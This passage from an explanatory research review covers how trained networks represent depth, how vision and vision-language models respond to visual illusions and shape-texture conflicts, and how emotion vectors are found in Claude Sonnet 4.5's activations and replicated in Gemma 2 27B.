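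Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and discarded those that were corrupted, offensive or had almost no depth, such as black-and-white comic art. After a further check, 617 remained. Invented scenes have no true distances, so the researchers used estimates from MiDaS, a separate network trained to judge depth. They fitted linear probes to the generator's activations on 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371. At the last step, the probes' average error was 0.47 on MiDaS's relative scale. The best probe on a copy of the generator with random weights had an error of 0.95, so most of the information came from training and not from the network's layout or the probe's flexibility.

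The depth information appeared early. The probes improved rapidly over the first five steps, when a person would still see mostly noise in the picture, and very little afterwards. In one example, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS could not do so from the half-finished picture until step 11. The generator seems to determine roughly where things are before it fills in their appearance.

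To test whether the generator used this information, Chen and colleagues took the depth map of a picture and shifted it sideways and vertically by 90 to 120 pixels. During the first three steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted map, then let the generator finish with the same description and starting noise. The new pictures had a median error of 0.63 from the shifted map, compared with 1.02 for the originals. A similar edit to a representation of foreground and background moved objects within the picture.

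These edits show that the representation influences the layout of the picture, but they are weaker evidence about distance itself, because shifting a depth map also shifts the outlines of everything in it. Chen and colleagues tried a more specific edit on a few pictures, adding a second object to the depth map and moving it steadily farther back. An extra object appeared in the picture and receded, sometimes blurring as a distant object would in a photograph. In one picture it also became smaller, but the researchers had already shrunk it in the edited map to match perspective, so the change in size may not have come from the generator.

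### Networks that learn from unlabelled pictures

Later researchers studied *self-supervised* networks, which train on tasks made from unlabelled data. DINOv2, for instance, learns to represent different views of the same picture consistently, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture, so neither is trained to estimate distance.

Danier and colleagues probed 20 vision networks for each of six depth cues. Depth Anything V2, a network trained to estimate depth, did best overall, but DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were both in the top five. Several networks without depth training even beat MiDaS. Probes also tended to recover depth best from the networks that did well on the cues. This is consistent with the networks inferring depth from the cues, but doesn't prove that they do.

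DINOv2's main weakness was texture. The texture test measured whether a network's activations could be used to tell which of two regions on a textured plane was nearer. Danier and colleagues flipped the images at random so that a region's height in the picture was not a clue to its depth. Three of the top four networks had been trained on several views of a scene. A surface looks different from each viewpoint, so this training did more to encourage learning fine detail. The result suggests that a network learns the cues that help with its training task and may miss others that people use easily.

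The training task also affects how easily a probe can read depth from a network. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, scored probes by the share of depth estimates that were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value. A linear probe scored 92% on DINOv2, 82% on iBOT, which combines the two kinds of training, and 60% on MAE. A much more powerful decoder, which could combine information from across the image, raised MAE's score to 70% and DINOv2's to 95%. MAE therefore held some depth information in a more scattered form, but even the powerful decoder recovered far less from MAE than from DINOv2.

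Zhou and colleagues also found that a few dozen directions in the activations contained nearly all the information the linear probes used. In DINOv2, depth was easiest to read at layer 21 of 24. It became harder to read in later layers, while the kinds of object in the scene became easier to read. DINOv2 never has to produce a depth map, and the researchers measured how removing directions from its activations affected their own probe. The experiment therefore shows where depth information is, but not whether DINOv2 uses it.

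### Learning from video

Predicting video seems to require depth more directly, because near and far things shift by different amounts when the camera moves. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several video models with Fast3R, a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. The best video model was WAN2.1-14B, a generator trained only on flat video. On a collection of cluttered scenes that Fast3R had not been trained on, a probe of WAN2.1-14B had a depth error of 0.32, compared with 0.51 for Fast3R and 0.53 for DINOv2. Fast3R was slightly better on a collection it had been trained on.

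The probe was a small transformer trained on three-dimensional data, so some of the depth perception may have come from the probe rather than the models. But the probe had the same design for every model, so the large differences between models are still informative. In the video generators, depth was easiest to read from the middle layers, at an early step of noise removal but not the first.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used no trained probe. They trained a network called BabyZWM on 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by 34 young children. The network received one full frame and a tenth of another taken a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. The few visible patches showed how the camera and the objects had moved, and the network had to infer how this movement changed the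 rest of the frame.

To test BabyZWM's depth perception, Aw and colleagues showed the trained network a left-eye and a right-eye view of a scene as if they were successive frames. They slightly altered a spot in one view and checked where the change appeared in the network's prediction of the other. A larger shift meant the spot was nearer. BabyZWM correctly identified the farther of two points more than 90% of the time. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most of the researchers' tests.

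The researchers supplied the rule that a larger shift means a nearer point, so the network only had to match points between two views. The test also doesn't show that it can judge depth from one picture. Even so, the experiment allows a much closer comparison with the infants described earlier, who develop depth perception from a few months of seeing and moving about. No photographer composed the frames, although the children chose where to look.

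### Several views and a human test

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) examines whether networks trained on several views of a scene perceive the shapes of objects as people do. The paper tests four such networks and concentrates on VGGT, the only one that reached human accuracy. VGGT is a general-purpose transformer with no geometrical rules built in. In training, it receives photographs taken from different places in the same scene and must predict where each camera was and how far away the surface at each pixel is.

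VGGT also outputs a confidence *c* for each depth estimate. If the estimate is off by *e*, the main part of the loss for that pixel is

*c*|*e*| − α log *c*,

where α is a constant. High confidence makes errors more costly, while the second term penalises low confidence. The slope with respect to *c* is |*e*| − α/*c*, which is zero when *c* = α/|*e*|. The network therefore does best if it halves its confidence whenever it should expect twice the error.

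Bonnen and colleagues used this confidence to test VGGT on a task it had not been trained for. Each trial had two pictures of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and the task was to pick the odd one out. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs and cars, and others were abstract shapes generated by a computer. The researchers gave VGGT the pictures two at a time. Confidence should be higher for two views of the same object, because they fit together as a single scene, than for views of different objects. The researchers therefore took the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as VGGT's answer. They did not adjust the network or fit a probe.

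More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials for comparison. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect performance 100%, people averaged 78.9%, equivalent to about 86% correct when choosing among three pictures. VGGT scored 83.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. People and VGGT also did about equally well on most individual kinds of object. DINOv2, which forms the first stage of VGGT, scored only 28.5% alone. That comparison somewhat favours VGGT, because DINOv2 processed each picture separately and the researchers could only compare its descriptions afterwards.

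The same trials were difficult for VGGT and for people. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues calculated how much more confident VGGT was about the matching pair than about the other two, then sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. People got 63% right in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5% in the group with the largest, and the correlation across groups was 0.83.

They compared reaction times in a similar way. VGGT has 24 layers after the DINOv2 stage, and the researchers looked for the earliest layer at which the odd picture stood out and still did in every later layer. People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials that VGGT solved earliest and 4.2 seconds on the slowest group, roughly 31 milliseconds more per layer. The correlation was 0.80.

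Both correlations are between averages over many trials, and averaging smooths out most of the variation. When Bonnen and colleagues controlled for the network's confidence, the link between layers and reaction time was still statistically significant, but the partial correlation was only 0.16. They acknowledge that the match in timing may simply reflect how hard each trial is for any observer. It need not mean that people and VGGT use the same method, since people look back and forth between the pictures while VGGT makes a single pass.

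### How much depth the training already contained

VGGT's depth perception is not an emergent trait, because its developers trained it on depth and camera position. Its ability to tell unfamiliar shapes apart did emerge from that training, as did its difficulty with the shapes people find hard. Bonnen and colleagues argue that the training signals resemble those people get from having two eyes and from sensing their own movement. The analogy is reasonable but loose. Two eyes provide a pair of slightly different images, from which the brain still has to work out depth, whereas VGGT's training data included the correct depths. The data also gave camera positions in one fixed frame of reference rather than as a record of VGGT's own movement.

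Other researchers have tried to remove the labels. *RayZer* (2025) describes a network that receives unlabelled views of a scene, estimates where the cameras were, and uses some of the views to generate the others. Its only feedback is how closely the generated views match the real pictures. Its new views were at least as good as those from earlier systems that were given the camera positions. However, *E-RayZer* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that the network had learned the scene's geometry only in part. Its camera estimates could be wrong as long as its other components could use them. It also relied partly on blending neighbouring frames, helped by labels that gave the order of the pictures.

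Zhao and colleagues removed those labels and had the network describe each scene as a collection of coloured blobs with definite positions in space. A fixed formula then drew the blobs as they would look from each estimated camera position. Training this way had previously failed, so they began with views that overlapped heavily and gradually moved on to harder sets. The network matched and sometimes beat a version of VGGT trained with labels under the same conditions.

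A network can therefore learn geometry from several views without depth labels, but in this case the developers replaced the labels with rules about how solid objects project onto an image. Zhao and colleagues consider some built-in bias of this kind essential. BabyZWM had no such rules, but its test required much less than a full reconstruction of the scene. Testing E-RayZer on the odd-one-out task would help show whether the match between VGGT and people depends on VGGT's depth labels.

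### Human mistakes and machine mistakes

People misjudge distance in consistent ways, so a network can be very accurate without seeing depth as people do. In *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) compared the depth estimates of 64 networks with those of 742 people, who had estimated distances in metres at marked points in 654 photographs of indoor scenes. All the networks had learned to estimate depth, but none had trained on human judgements, so any human-like errors were emergent even though the depth perception was not.

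Two sets of estimates can agree simply because both are right. To remove this effect, Kubota and Fukiage used a partial correlation. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between two sets of estimates, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with the true distances, the partial correlation is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √[(1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)].

Error similarity was about 0.81 between two random halves of the participants, so people share most of their errors. Between people and networks, it was usually 0.15 to 0.2, and at best about 0.4. The networks resembled one another more than they resembled people.

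On average, people's estimates followed the curve 2.37 × *Z*^0.543 − 0.81, where *Z* is the true distance in metres. A point 2 metres away seemed to be at about 2.6 metres, and one 8 metres away at about 6.5. Kubota and Fukiage then described the remaining distortion of each picture as a stretch, a shift and a tilt, and looked for the same errors in the 31 networks that gave distances in metres:

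| Error | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Large distances compressed | Strongly | In most networks, but less |
| Lower parts of the picture judged nearer | By over 4 metres from top to bottom | Slightly in most; reversed in some trained on street scenes |
| One side of a particular picture judged nearer | Consistently across people | Modest agreement with people |
| Two points put in the wrong order, after allowing for these distortions | 3.5% of pairs | More often in every network, and mostly for different pairs |

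The shared compression may have the same cause as the optimal observer's errors about speed. Cues are less reliable at a distance, so a good guess leans towards the most common distances. But some training losses give less weight to errors about distant points, which could also produce compression. Kubota and Fukiage cannot tell which explanation is right. They also fitted four adjustable numbers to only eight points per picture, so the fit may have absorbed some other kinds of error.

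Kubota and Fukiage found almost no relation between a network's accuracy in metres and the overall similarity of its errors to people's. But when they compared each kind of distortion separately, the more accurate networks made more human-like errors. This relation was strongest for the small errors left over after the fit.

Kubota and Fukiage's *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, a larger benchmark first posted in December 2025, is less encouraging. It covers 69 networks and adds 652 street scenes to the indoor ones, with new human judgements at 16 points in each picture. In both settings, the most human-like networks had intermediate accuracy. The most accurate networks made errors similar to one another's but different from people's, despite their varied designs. A network's similarity to people indoors also correlated only weakly (0.28) with its similarity outdoors.

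The two studies are compatible, because the first had already found signs that overall similarity rises and then falls as accuracy improves. A poor network probably makes many errors unrelated to how people see. As it improves, it learns to use some of the cues people use and makes some of their mistakes. Further training on a particular kind of scene may remove mistakes that people still make, leaving errors that depend more on the dataset.

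### What the training task requires

The results support the task-demand route for depth, but in a weaker form than its definition suggests. Networks acquired depth information from tasks as different as removing noise, describing pictures consistently and predicting the next moment of a video. Imitation does not easily explain this, especially in BabyZWM, which learned without captions or photographers' pictures. But a network does not always need accurate depth to do a visual task well. RayZer drew convincing new views partly by blending frames. In Danier and colleagues' tests, a simple probe got depth roughly right for 88% of pixels with DINOv2 but only 44% with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which seldom depend on exact distances. How much a network learns about depth seems to depend on how often a mistake about distance would spoil its output, and on whether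 it can find an easier way to avoid the mistake.

The case for human-like errors is weaker. The most accurate networks generally do not make the same mistakes as people, which suggests that those mistakes are not simply the best guesses anyone could make from a picture. People learn about distance by looking, reaching and walking, and they have to cope with many more kinds of scene than one benchmark contains. Training a network to match measured distances in photographs does not push it towards the mistakes that come with that wider experience.

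## Visual illusions in trained networks

Networks that judge distance accurately often make different mistakes from people. Visual illusions are a more precise test for shared mistakes, because psychologists know which pictures mislead people, in which direction and often by how much. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. If a network not trained on illusions misjudged the lines as people do, it might have learned to process them in a similar way.

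### What a shared mistake can show

When two observers make the same mistake about a line, the line alone can't explain their agreement, as it might if they had both judged it correctly. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, compares illusions to error messages, which can be more informative to a programmer than a series of passed checks.

Equal accuracy can hide different mistakes. A person and a network may both recognise 90% of the objects in a set of photographs but fail on different ones. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, compared people and networks by their *error consistency*. If *o* is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and *e* is the share to expect from their accuracies alone, error consistency is

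κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the pictures if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure scores 82% agreement as zero. On 17 sets of distorted or altered pictures, the most human-like network scored 0.31 for agreement with people, and a standard classifier scored 0.21. People agreed with one another considerably more. The measure does not take into account which wrong answer was given. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a clock, they count as agreeing.

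Illusions avoid that problem because a system that sees them as people do should give a particular wrong answer. However, the famous ones are all over the internet, along with explanations. Jaini and colleagues found that image generators could turn the duck-rabbit drawing into either a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, the two ways people see it. The drawing dates from 1892 and probably appeared many times in the generators' training data, so a fair test needs new pictures.

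A test for an illusion also needs controls that keep the general look of the figure but remove whatever causes the illusion. Otherwise a network could give the expected answer merely because the figure looks familiar. Experimenters should vary the strength of the illusion as well. A network that picks one of two lines at random will agree with people half the time, but its mistakes are unlikely to increase and decrease with theirs. Finally, experimenters must check that the network can detect a real difference of the same kind.

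Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, met most of these conditions. They studied the Rotating Snakes illusion, in which rings of repeated elements seem to turn because the steps in brightness within each element are uneven. For the controls, they rearranged the steps so that people no longer see motion. They gave both kinds of picture to ten networks that estimate motion in video, sometimes shifting the picture slightly to simulate an eye movement. Nearly all the networks detected real rotation, but only one, called Dual, showed anything like the illusion. It did so for the grey and blue-yellow versions and not for their controls, but it often estimated the wrong direction of rotation for the red-green version. Dual's developers had built in filters modelled on the visual cortex, so its partial success is weak evidence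 about whether ordinary training produces the illusion.

### Brightness illusions inside image generators

A grey patch looks darker on a white background than on a black one. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for traces of such illusions inside six networks trained to remove noise from images and three trained to classify them. They used 35 colour pictures, each with two physically identical regions that look different to people because of their surroundings. They passed each picture through a network once and compared the activations for the two regions. They measured the effect as *d*, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across pictures.

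Ranka and Chopra's main network was trained on photographs of churches. Like many image generators, it compresses a picture into a compact description and then expands it. The effect was concentrated in the narrow middle part of the network, where *d* reached 0.66. In matched pictures without the misleading surroundings, the difference in activation was less than half as large. The effect in the middle part also fell sharply when they shuffled the pixels within one of the regions, so it depended on how the pixels were arranged.

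The training task seemed to matter more than the design. A transformer trained to remove noise reached 0.71, while a classifier with a similar design reached 0.29. But one of several untrained copies of the first transformer reached 0.74, so a network's design can sometimes produce an equally large effect without training.

Ranka and Chopra also compared the activations with FLODOG, a model that predicts how bright each point of a picture will look to people. The rank correlation was 0.78 for grey patches on contrasting backgrounds and 0.70 for the Hermann grid, in which people see dark smudges where white lines cross. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and noise level, and they come from layers outside the narrow middle. For the 35 colour pictures, the average correlation was about zero, unsurprisingly, because FLODOG does not cover colour. In a separate test with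 the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change the apparent size of a central one, the activation difference rose almost perfectly in step with the strength of the illusion. Untrained networks showed an equally regular relation, but its direction varied with their random starting weights.

Interventions showed that the network used this activity internally. Setting 140 illusion-sensitive channels to zero at one layer weakened the effect at a later layer by 44%, compared with 5% for random sets of the same size. Ranka and Chopra had chosen the channels using the same pictures, so they repeated the test on pictures they had not used to choose them. The typical reduction fell to 22%.

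They then took activations from an illusion picture and inserted them while the network was reconstructing the matched picture without the illusion. If Δ is the difference in brightness between the two regions, the share of the illusion picture's difference that reached the output is

(Δ after insertion − Δ without insertion) / (Δ in the illusion picture − Δ in the matched picture).

The result was about zero in all four networks tested. The researchers call such activity a *perceptual phantom* because it affects processing inside the network but changes no pixel in the finished picture.

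This makes it hard to argue that the network "sees" the illusion. The two grey patches do differ in how strongly they contrast with their surroundings, so a network that registers this difference has made no error. A person under the illusion mistakes this difference in contrast for a difference between the patches themselves. In the terms used earlier, the network represents something related to the illusion, but the representation does not govern its output.

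The unchanged pixels don't prove that the network isn't subject to the illusion either. Training penalises a denoising network for every pixel it gets wrong, so a network that reproduced the patches as people see them would do worse. Someone copying the picture with a colour chart would also mix the same grey for both patches, while still seeing two different greys. But that person could report the difference, while the network has no output besides the image that could reveal a misjudgement.

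Illusions seem to appear in the output of some networks. In 2019 Alex Gomez-Villa and colleagues reported that networks trained to restore damaged images shifted brightness and colour in the direction of human illusions. In 2025 they found similar colour shifts in the half-finished pictures that image generators produce. Ranka and Chopra suspect the later result arose because noise destroys a patch's surroundings faster than the patch. If so, the shifts would reflect how noise affects pictures more than how the network perceives them.

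### Biases learned from the training pictures

People tend to see a faint tilted line as closer to horizontal or vertical than it is. When the line is clear but the observer's own processing is noisy, for instance after a very brief glimpse, the bias often reverses and the line seems more tilted. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, obtained both biases from one small network.

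The network was trained on small striped patches, most of which were close to horizontal or vertical, as edges in natural scenes tend to be. An encoder compressed each patch into five numbers, and a generator rebuilt the patch from them. A third component, the discriminator, learned to distinguish real patches paired with their codes from generated patches paired with random codes. The encoder and generator learned to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable while keeping the rebuilt patch close to the original.

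The noisier the patch, the more the rebuilt stripes leaned towards horizontal or vertical, because the best guess moves towards what is common when the evidence is poor. The optimal observer underestimates the speed of faint patterns for much the same reason.

The opposite bias arises because the network's code changes more per degree near common tilts, such as vertical, roughly as the theory of efficient coding predicts. Suppose that turning a line one degree towards vertical changes the code by two units, while turning it one degree away changes the code by only one. Random noise of two units would then move the estimate either 1 degree towards vertical or 2 degrees away, which averages half a degree away.

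Nobody trained the network to have either bias. The first followed from the training pictures, but to produce the second, Jeon and colleagues had to add noise to the code, and the size of that bias depended on the rule they chose for combining the noisy estimates. They compared the network with people only qualitatively, without fitting it to human measurements.

Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, looked for human biases in 25 full-sized image and video generators by using their own training loss. A generator's loss on a picture is a rough measure of how unlike the training data the picture is. Losses on single pictures mostly reflect how complicated the picture is, and they hardly correlated with people's ratings of how natural it looked. Fukiage therefore altered each picture and calculated

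*u* = *L*(altered) − *L*(original).

One set of pictures tested the Thatcher effect, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down in a photograph makes a face look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. On a standardised scale, turning these features changed people's ratings of 140 faces by 2.73 when the faces were upright and by 1.09 when they were inverted. The median changes in the generators' losses were 2.24 and 0.84, respectively.

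Across individual pairs of faces, *u* correlated with the change in human ratings at 0.75 for the median generator and 0.84 for the best. Much of this correlation came from the large gap between upright and inverted faces, and the median fell to 0.41 once Fukiage removed that gap. Correlations were lower for a second set of pictures with inconsistent shadows, reflections or lighting, with a median of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.64. People and generators were both sensitive to a wrongly turned shadow when the object had an obvious direction, such as a teapot, but less so for some other shapes. People objected strongly when a reflection was slightly the wrong colour, while the generators' losses changed relatively little.

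Faces are usually the right way up in both photographs and everyday life, so similar experience could explain the Thatcher effect in both generators and people. Post-training on human preferences is not necessary for the effect, since a generator trained only on ImageNet still reached a correlation of 0.58 on the faces. However, Fukiage acknowledges that people's preferences may have influenced which pictures the generators learned from. The researcher calculates *u*, rather than the generator making a judgement. It shows which pictures a generator has learned to expect, and those expectations resemble people's only in some respects.

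### Perceiving an illusion or recalling a description

Vision-language models accept pictures and text and answer in text, so an experimenter can show them an illusion and ask about it. But their training text also describes illusions, so a model might answer from those descriptions without comparing the lines in the picture.

Ullman tested for this by taking ten famous illusions and making a version of each in which things are as they seem, such as arrows whose shafts really differ greatly in length, or a duck that is plainly a duck. He calls these *illusion-illusions*. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the three models that were best at recognising genuine illusions, also reported most of the illusion-illusions as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the simple control pictures that Ullman had included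 to check basic competence. Someone who knew the original figure might mistake an illusion-illusion for it at a glance, but would correct the mistake on looking again.

These models were from 2024. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 later ones on 27 illusions. They altered the pictures in ten steps so that, for example, lines that had only looked different really were different. They also made matched pairs of pictures without the fins, circles or other features that cause the illusion. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as whether two lines were the same and whether they were different.

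GPT-5 scored 92% on the original illusions and 4% on the altered ones. Without the misleading features, its score fell only from 97% to 52%. The ratio of the two drops is

(91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97,

so the same kind of change cost GPT-5 about twice as much when the picture looked like a famous illusion. A high score on the originals is also not a sign of human-like perception, since the correct answer was the physical truth and not what people see. GPT-5 seems to have learned that the lines in such pictures are the same length, and to have given that answer even when they weren't.

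Other models behaved differently. The ratio was 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its score on altered illusions of size rose by 64 percentage points, but its score on the originals fell by 84. It may have begun to see the lines as people do, or to report differences everywhere.

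*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) found better evidence of human-like responses in newer models. Watanabe made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended reasoning. Every illusion had a normal version, a reversed one and a control without the misleading features. He asked about each drawing in eight ways, some neutral, some naming the illusion, and some beginning with the true answer or a false one. He collected 460,800 answers.

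When Watanabe asked which line was *actually* longer, the models gave the illusory answer between 0.4% and 13% of the time. When he told them that the lines were equal and asked which *looked* longer, they gave it 71% to 89% of the time. People also continue to see an illusion after learning the truth. But the second question invites the model to name a side, so Watanabe counted how often the named side was the one that people would choose:

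*D* = *n*(illusory side) / [*n*(illusory side) + *n*(other side)].

A model that always chose "top" would score 0.5, because reversing the figure moves the illusion to the other side. Sonnet with extended reasoning scored 0.85 even after being told the truth. It responded to the misleading features in 16 of the 25 illusions, by this measure or a similar one for yes-or-no questions. Haiku without extended reasoning did so in only six.

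The controls showed that the models reached the same answers as people in a different way. The Kanizsa figure consists of notched discs that seem to mark the corners of a bright triangle. With the notches turned outwards, people see no triangle, but the models reported one at least 90% of the time. Three other figures, two of which appear to move, gave similar results. Results for the Rotating Snakes illusion were mixed. Both models nearly always described the motionless control as turning, so they were probably answering from familiarity with the illusion. But on the real illusion, Sonnet with extended reasoning was right 99% of the time about which direction people see, whereas Haiku did no better than chance.

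Reversing a figure rules out a fixed answer, but a model could still have read which kind of fins makes a line look longer and applied that rule to the new drawing. Watanabe accepts that his data cannot distinguish this from perceiving the illusion. The correct answers about actual length are also less informative than they seem, because the lines in the illusion pictures were always equal and the real 10% differences appeared only in the controls. A model could therefore have passed by answering "same" whenever it recognised a famous figure, a habit Sun and colleagues found in GPT-5.

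A test that measured the size of the illusion would be harder to pass by recall. An experimenter could gradually lengthen the line that looks shorter until the model chose each line equally often, then repeat this with different fin angles. Books commonly state which line looks longer, but rarely by how much at each angle. If the model's results matched those measured in people, recall of text it had been trained on would be a poor explanation.

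### Texture, shape and mistakes that people don't make

One well-known mismatch concerns how networks recognise objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually answered "cat", while convolutional networks usually answered "elephant". The researchers calculated *shape bias* as

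*N*(shape) / [*N*(shape) + *N*(texture)],

where *N* counts the answers that matched each cue. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 22%. When they trained the same design on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped, it scored 81%. The architecture therefore didn't force the network to rely on texture. Ordinary photographs had simply made texture an easy way to do the task.

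Some later networks are much closer to people on this test. Jaini and colleagues turned image generators into classifiers by adding noise to a picture, having the generator restore it under each possible label, and choosing the label whose restoration came closest. Their results and those of Geirhos and colleagues compare as follows:

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| Imagen, an image generator | 99% |
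| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 93% |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 81% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs | 22% |

Jaini and colleagues suspect that removing noise makes an image generator rely more on the overall structure of a picture. The generators' shape bias is emergent, since nobody designed it in.

However, the score needs careful reading because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. An observer who named the shape in nine pictures out of 100, the texture in one and something wrong in the rest would score 90%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that some of the supposed textures contain recognisable outlines. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which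 favoured texture in the networks. They also note that people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have favoured shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from images. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, so the older training caused much of the gap between the first network and people.

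That result has met an objection too. Shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, measured damage by how far each change blurred the boundaries between categories of object. If *J* is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

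1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original).

When blurring and warping were compared at equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which again suggests that they depend more on texture. But blurring also weakened the outlines in the pictures, so this result is unlikely to settle the dispute. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues. Standard networks still favoured texture, but networks trained with guidance from language moved markedly towards shape, so texture bias persists but is not universal in trained networks.

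*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews machine mistakes that resemble human illusions and others that have no human counterpart. It describes image classifiers that respond to brightness and size illusions somewhat as people do, although their developers trained them only to recognise objects. As an example of the second kind, it describes a captioning model that called two bears "two sheep in a field" after someone had changed the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Vision-language models also sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, apparently because the words usually go together. Context misleads people too, in most of the classical illusions.

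## Emotion representations inside language models

A vision-language model's answers often do not show whether it perceived an illusion or recalled a description of one. A chatbot's angry or cheerful replies are similarly ambiguous, so researchers have looked for representations of emotion in language models' activations. In the most extensive study, published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. Two independent studies have since repeated parts of this work on models with public weights.

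### How to find an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, including "afraid", "amused", "angry" and "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence or a chef who gets a harsh review, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so Claude had to convey a character's anger through actions, posture, speech and thoughts. Without the ban, the method might have found only the model's response to the word "angry".

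The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, mostly using a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. If *h̄*ₑ is the average over all the stories about emotion *e*, and *h̄* is the average across all the emotions, the raw vector is

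*v*ₑ = *h̄*ₑ − *h̄*.

The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of what comes from the topics or from Claude's way of writing fiction.

The raw vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on dialogues with no emotional content and calculated their *principal components*, the directions along which they varied most. They took enough components *p*₁, *p*₂, … to account for half of the variation, and removed from each emotion vector the part that lay along them:

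*v*ₑ′ = *v*ₑ − Σₖ (*v*ₑ · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ.

A direction that varies a lot in emotionless conversation probably reflects something other than emotion, such as sentence structure. The main findings also held for the raw vectors.

On a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. A more demanding test varied only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol. The user writes that they feel great and their pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, than when it was 1,000. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger, not the user's tone.

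### Pleasantness and intensity

Psychologists often describe emotions by their *valence*, or how pleasant they are, and their *arousal*, or how intense they are. Terror is unpleasant and high in arousal, while serenity is pleasant and low in arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the principal components of the 171 vectors and compared them with people's ratings of 45 of the corresponding emotion words. The first component accounted for about a quarter of the variation and correlated with valence at 0.81. The second correlated with arousal at 0.66. Similar emotions had similar vectors, with anger, hostility and frustration forming one group.

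The researchers did not find this surprising. They expected that even *word embeddings*, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, might show a similar structure. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (September 2026) tested this with Google's Gemma 2 27B. Averaging the embeddings of the tokens in each story, without running the network, gave a correlation with valence of 0.48, compared with 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the network. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already pointed in nearly the same direction in the embeddings. The correlation with arousal, however, was only 0.18 in the embeddings and rose to 0.67 in the network. Much of the valence structure therefore comes from the words in the stories, but the network's layers compute most of the arousal structure.

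Hollowell followed the original procedure as closely as possible, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. He tested a base Gemma model, so post-training cannot explain the structure. He counted valence as replicated but not arousal, although the arousal correlation nearly matched Claude's. He required each result to hold across different layers and different numbers of emotions, and arousal lined up with the second component only in the later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

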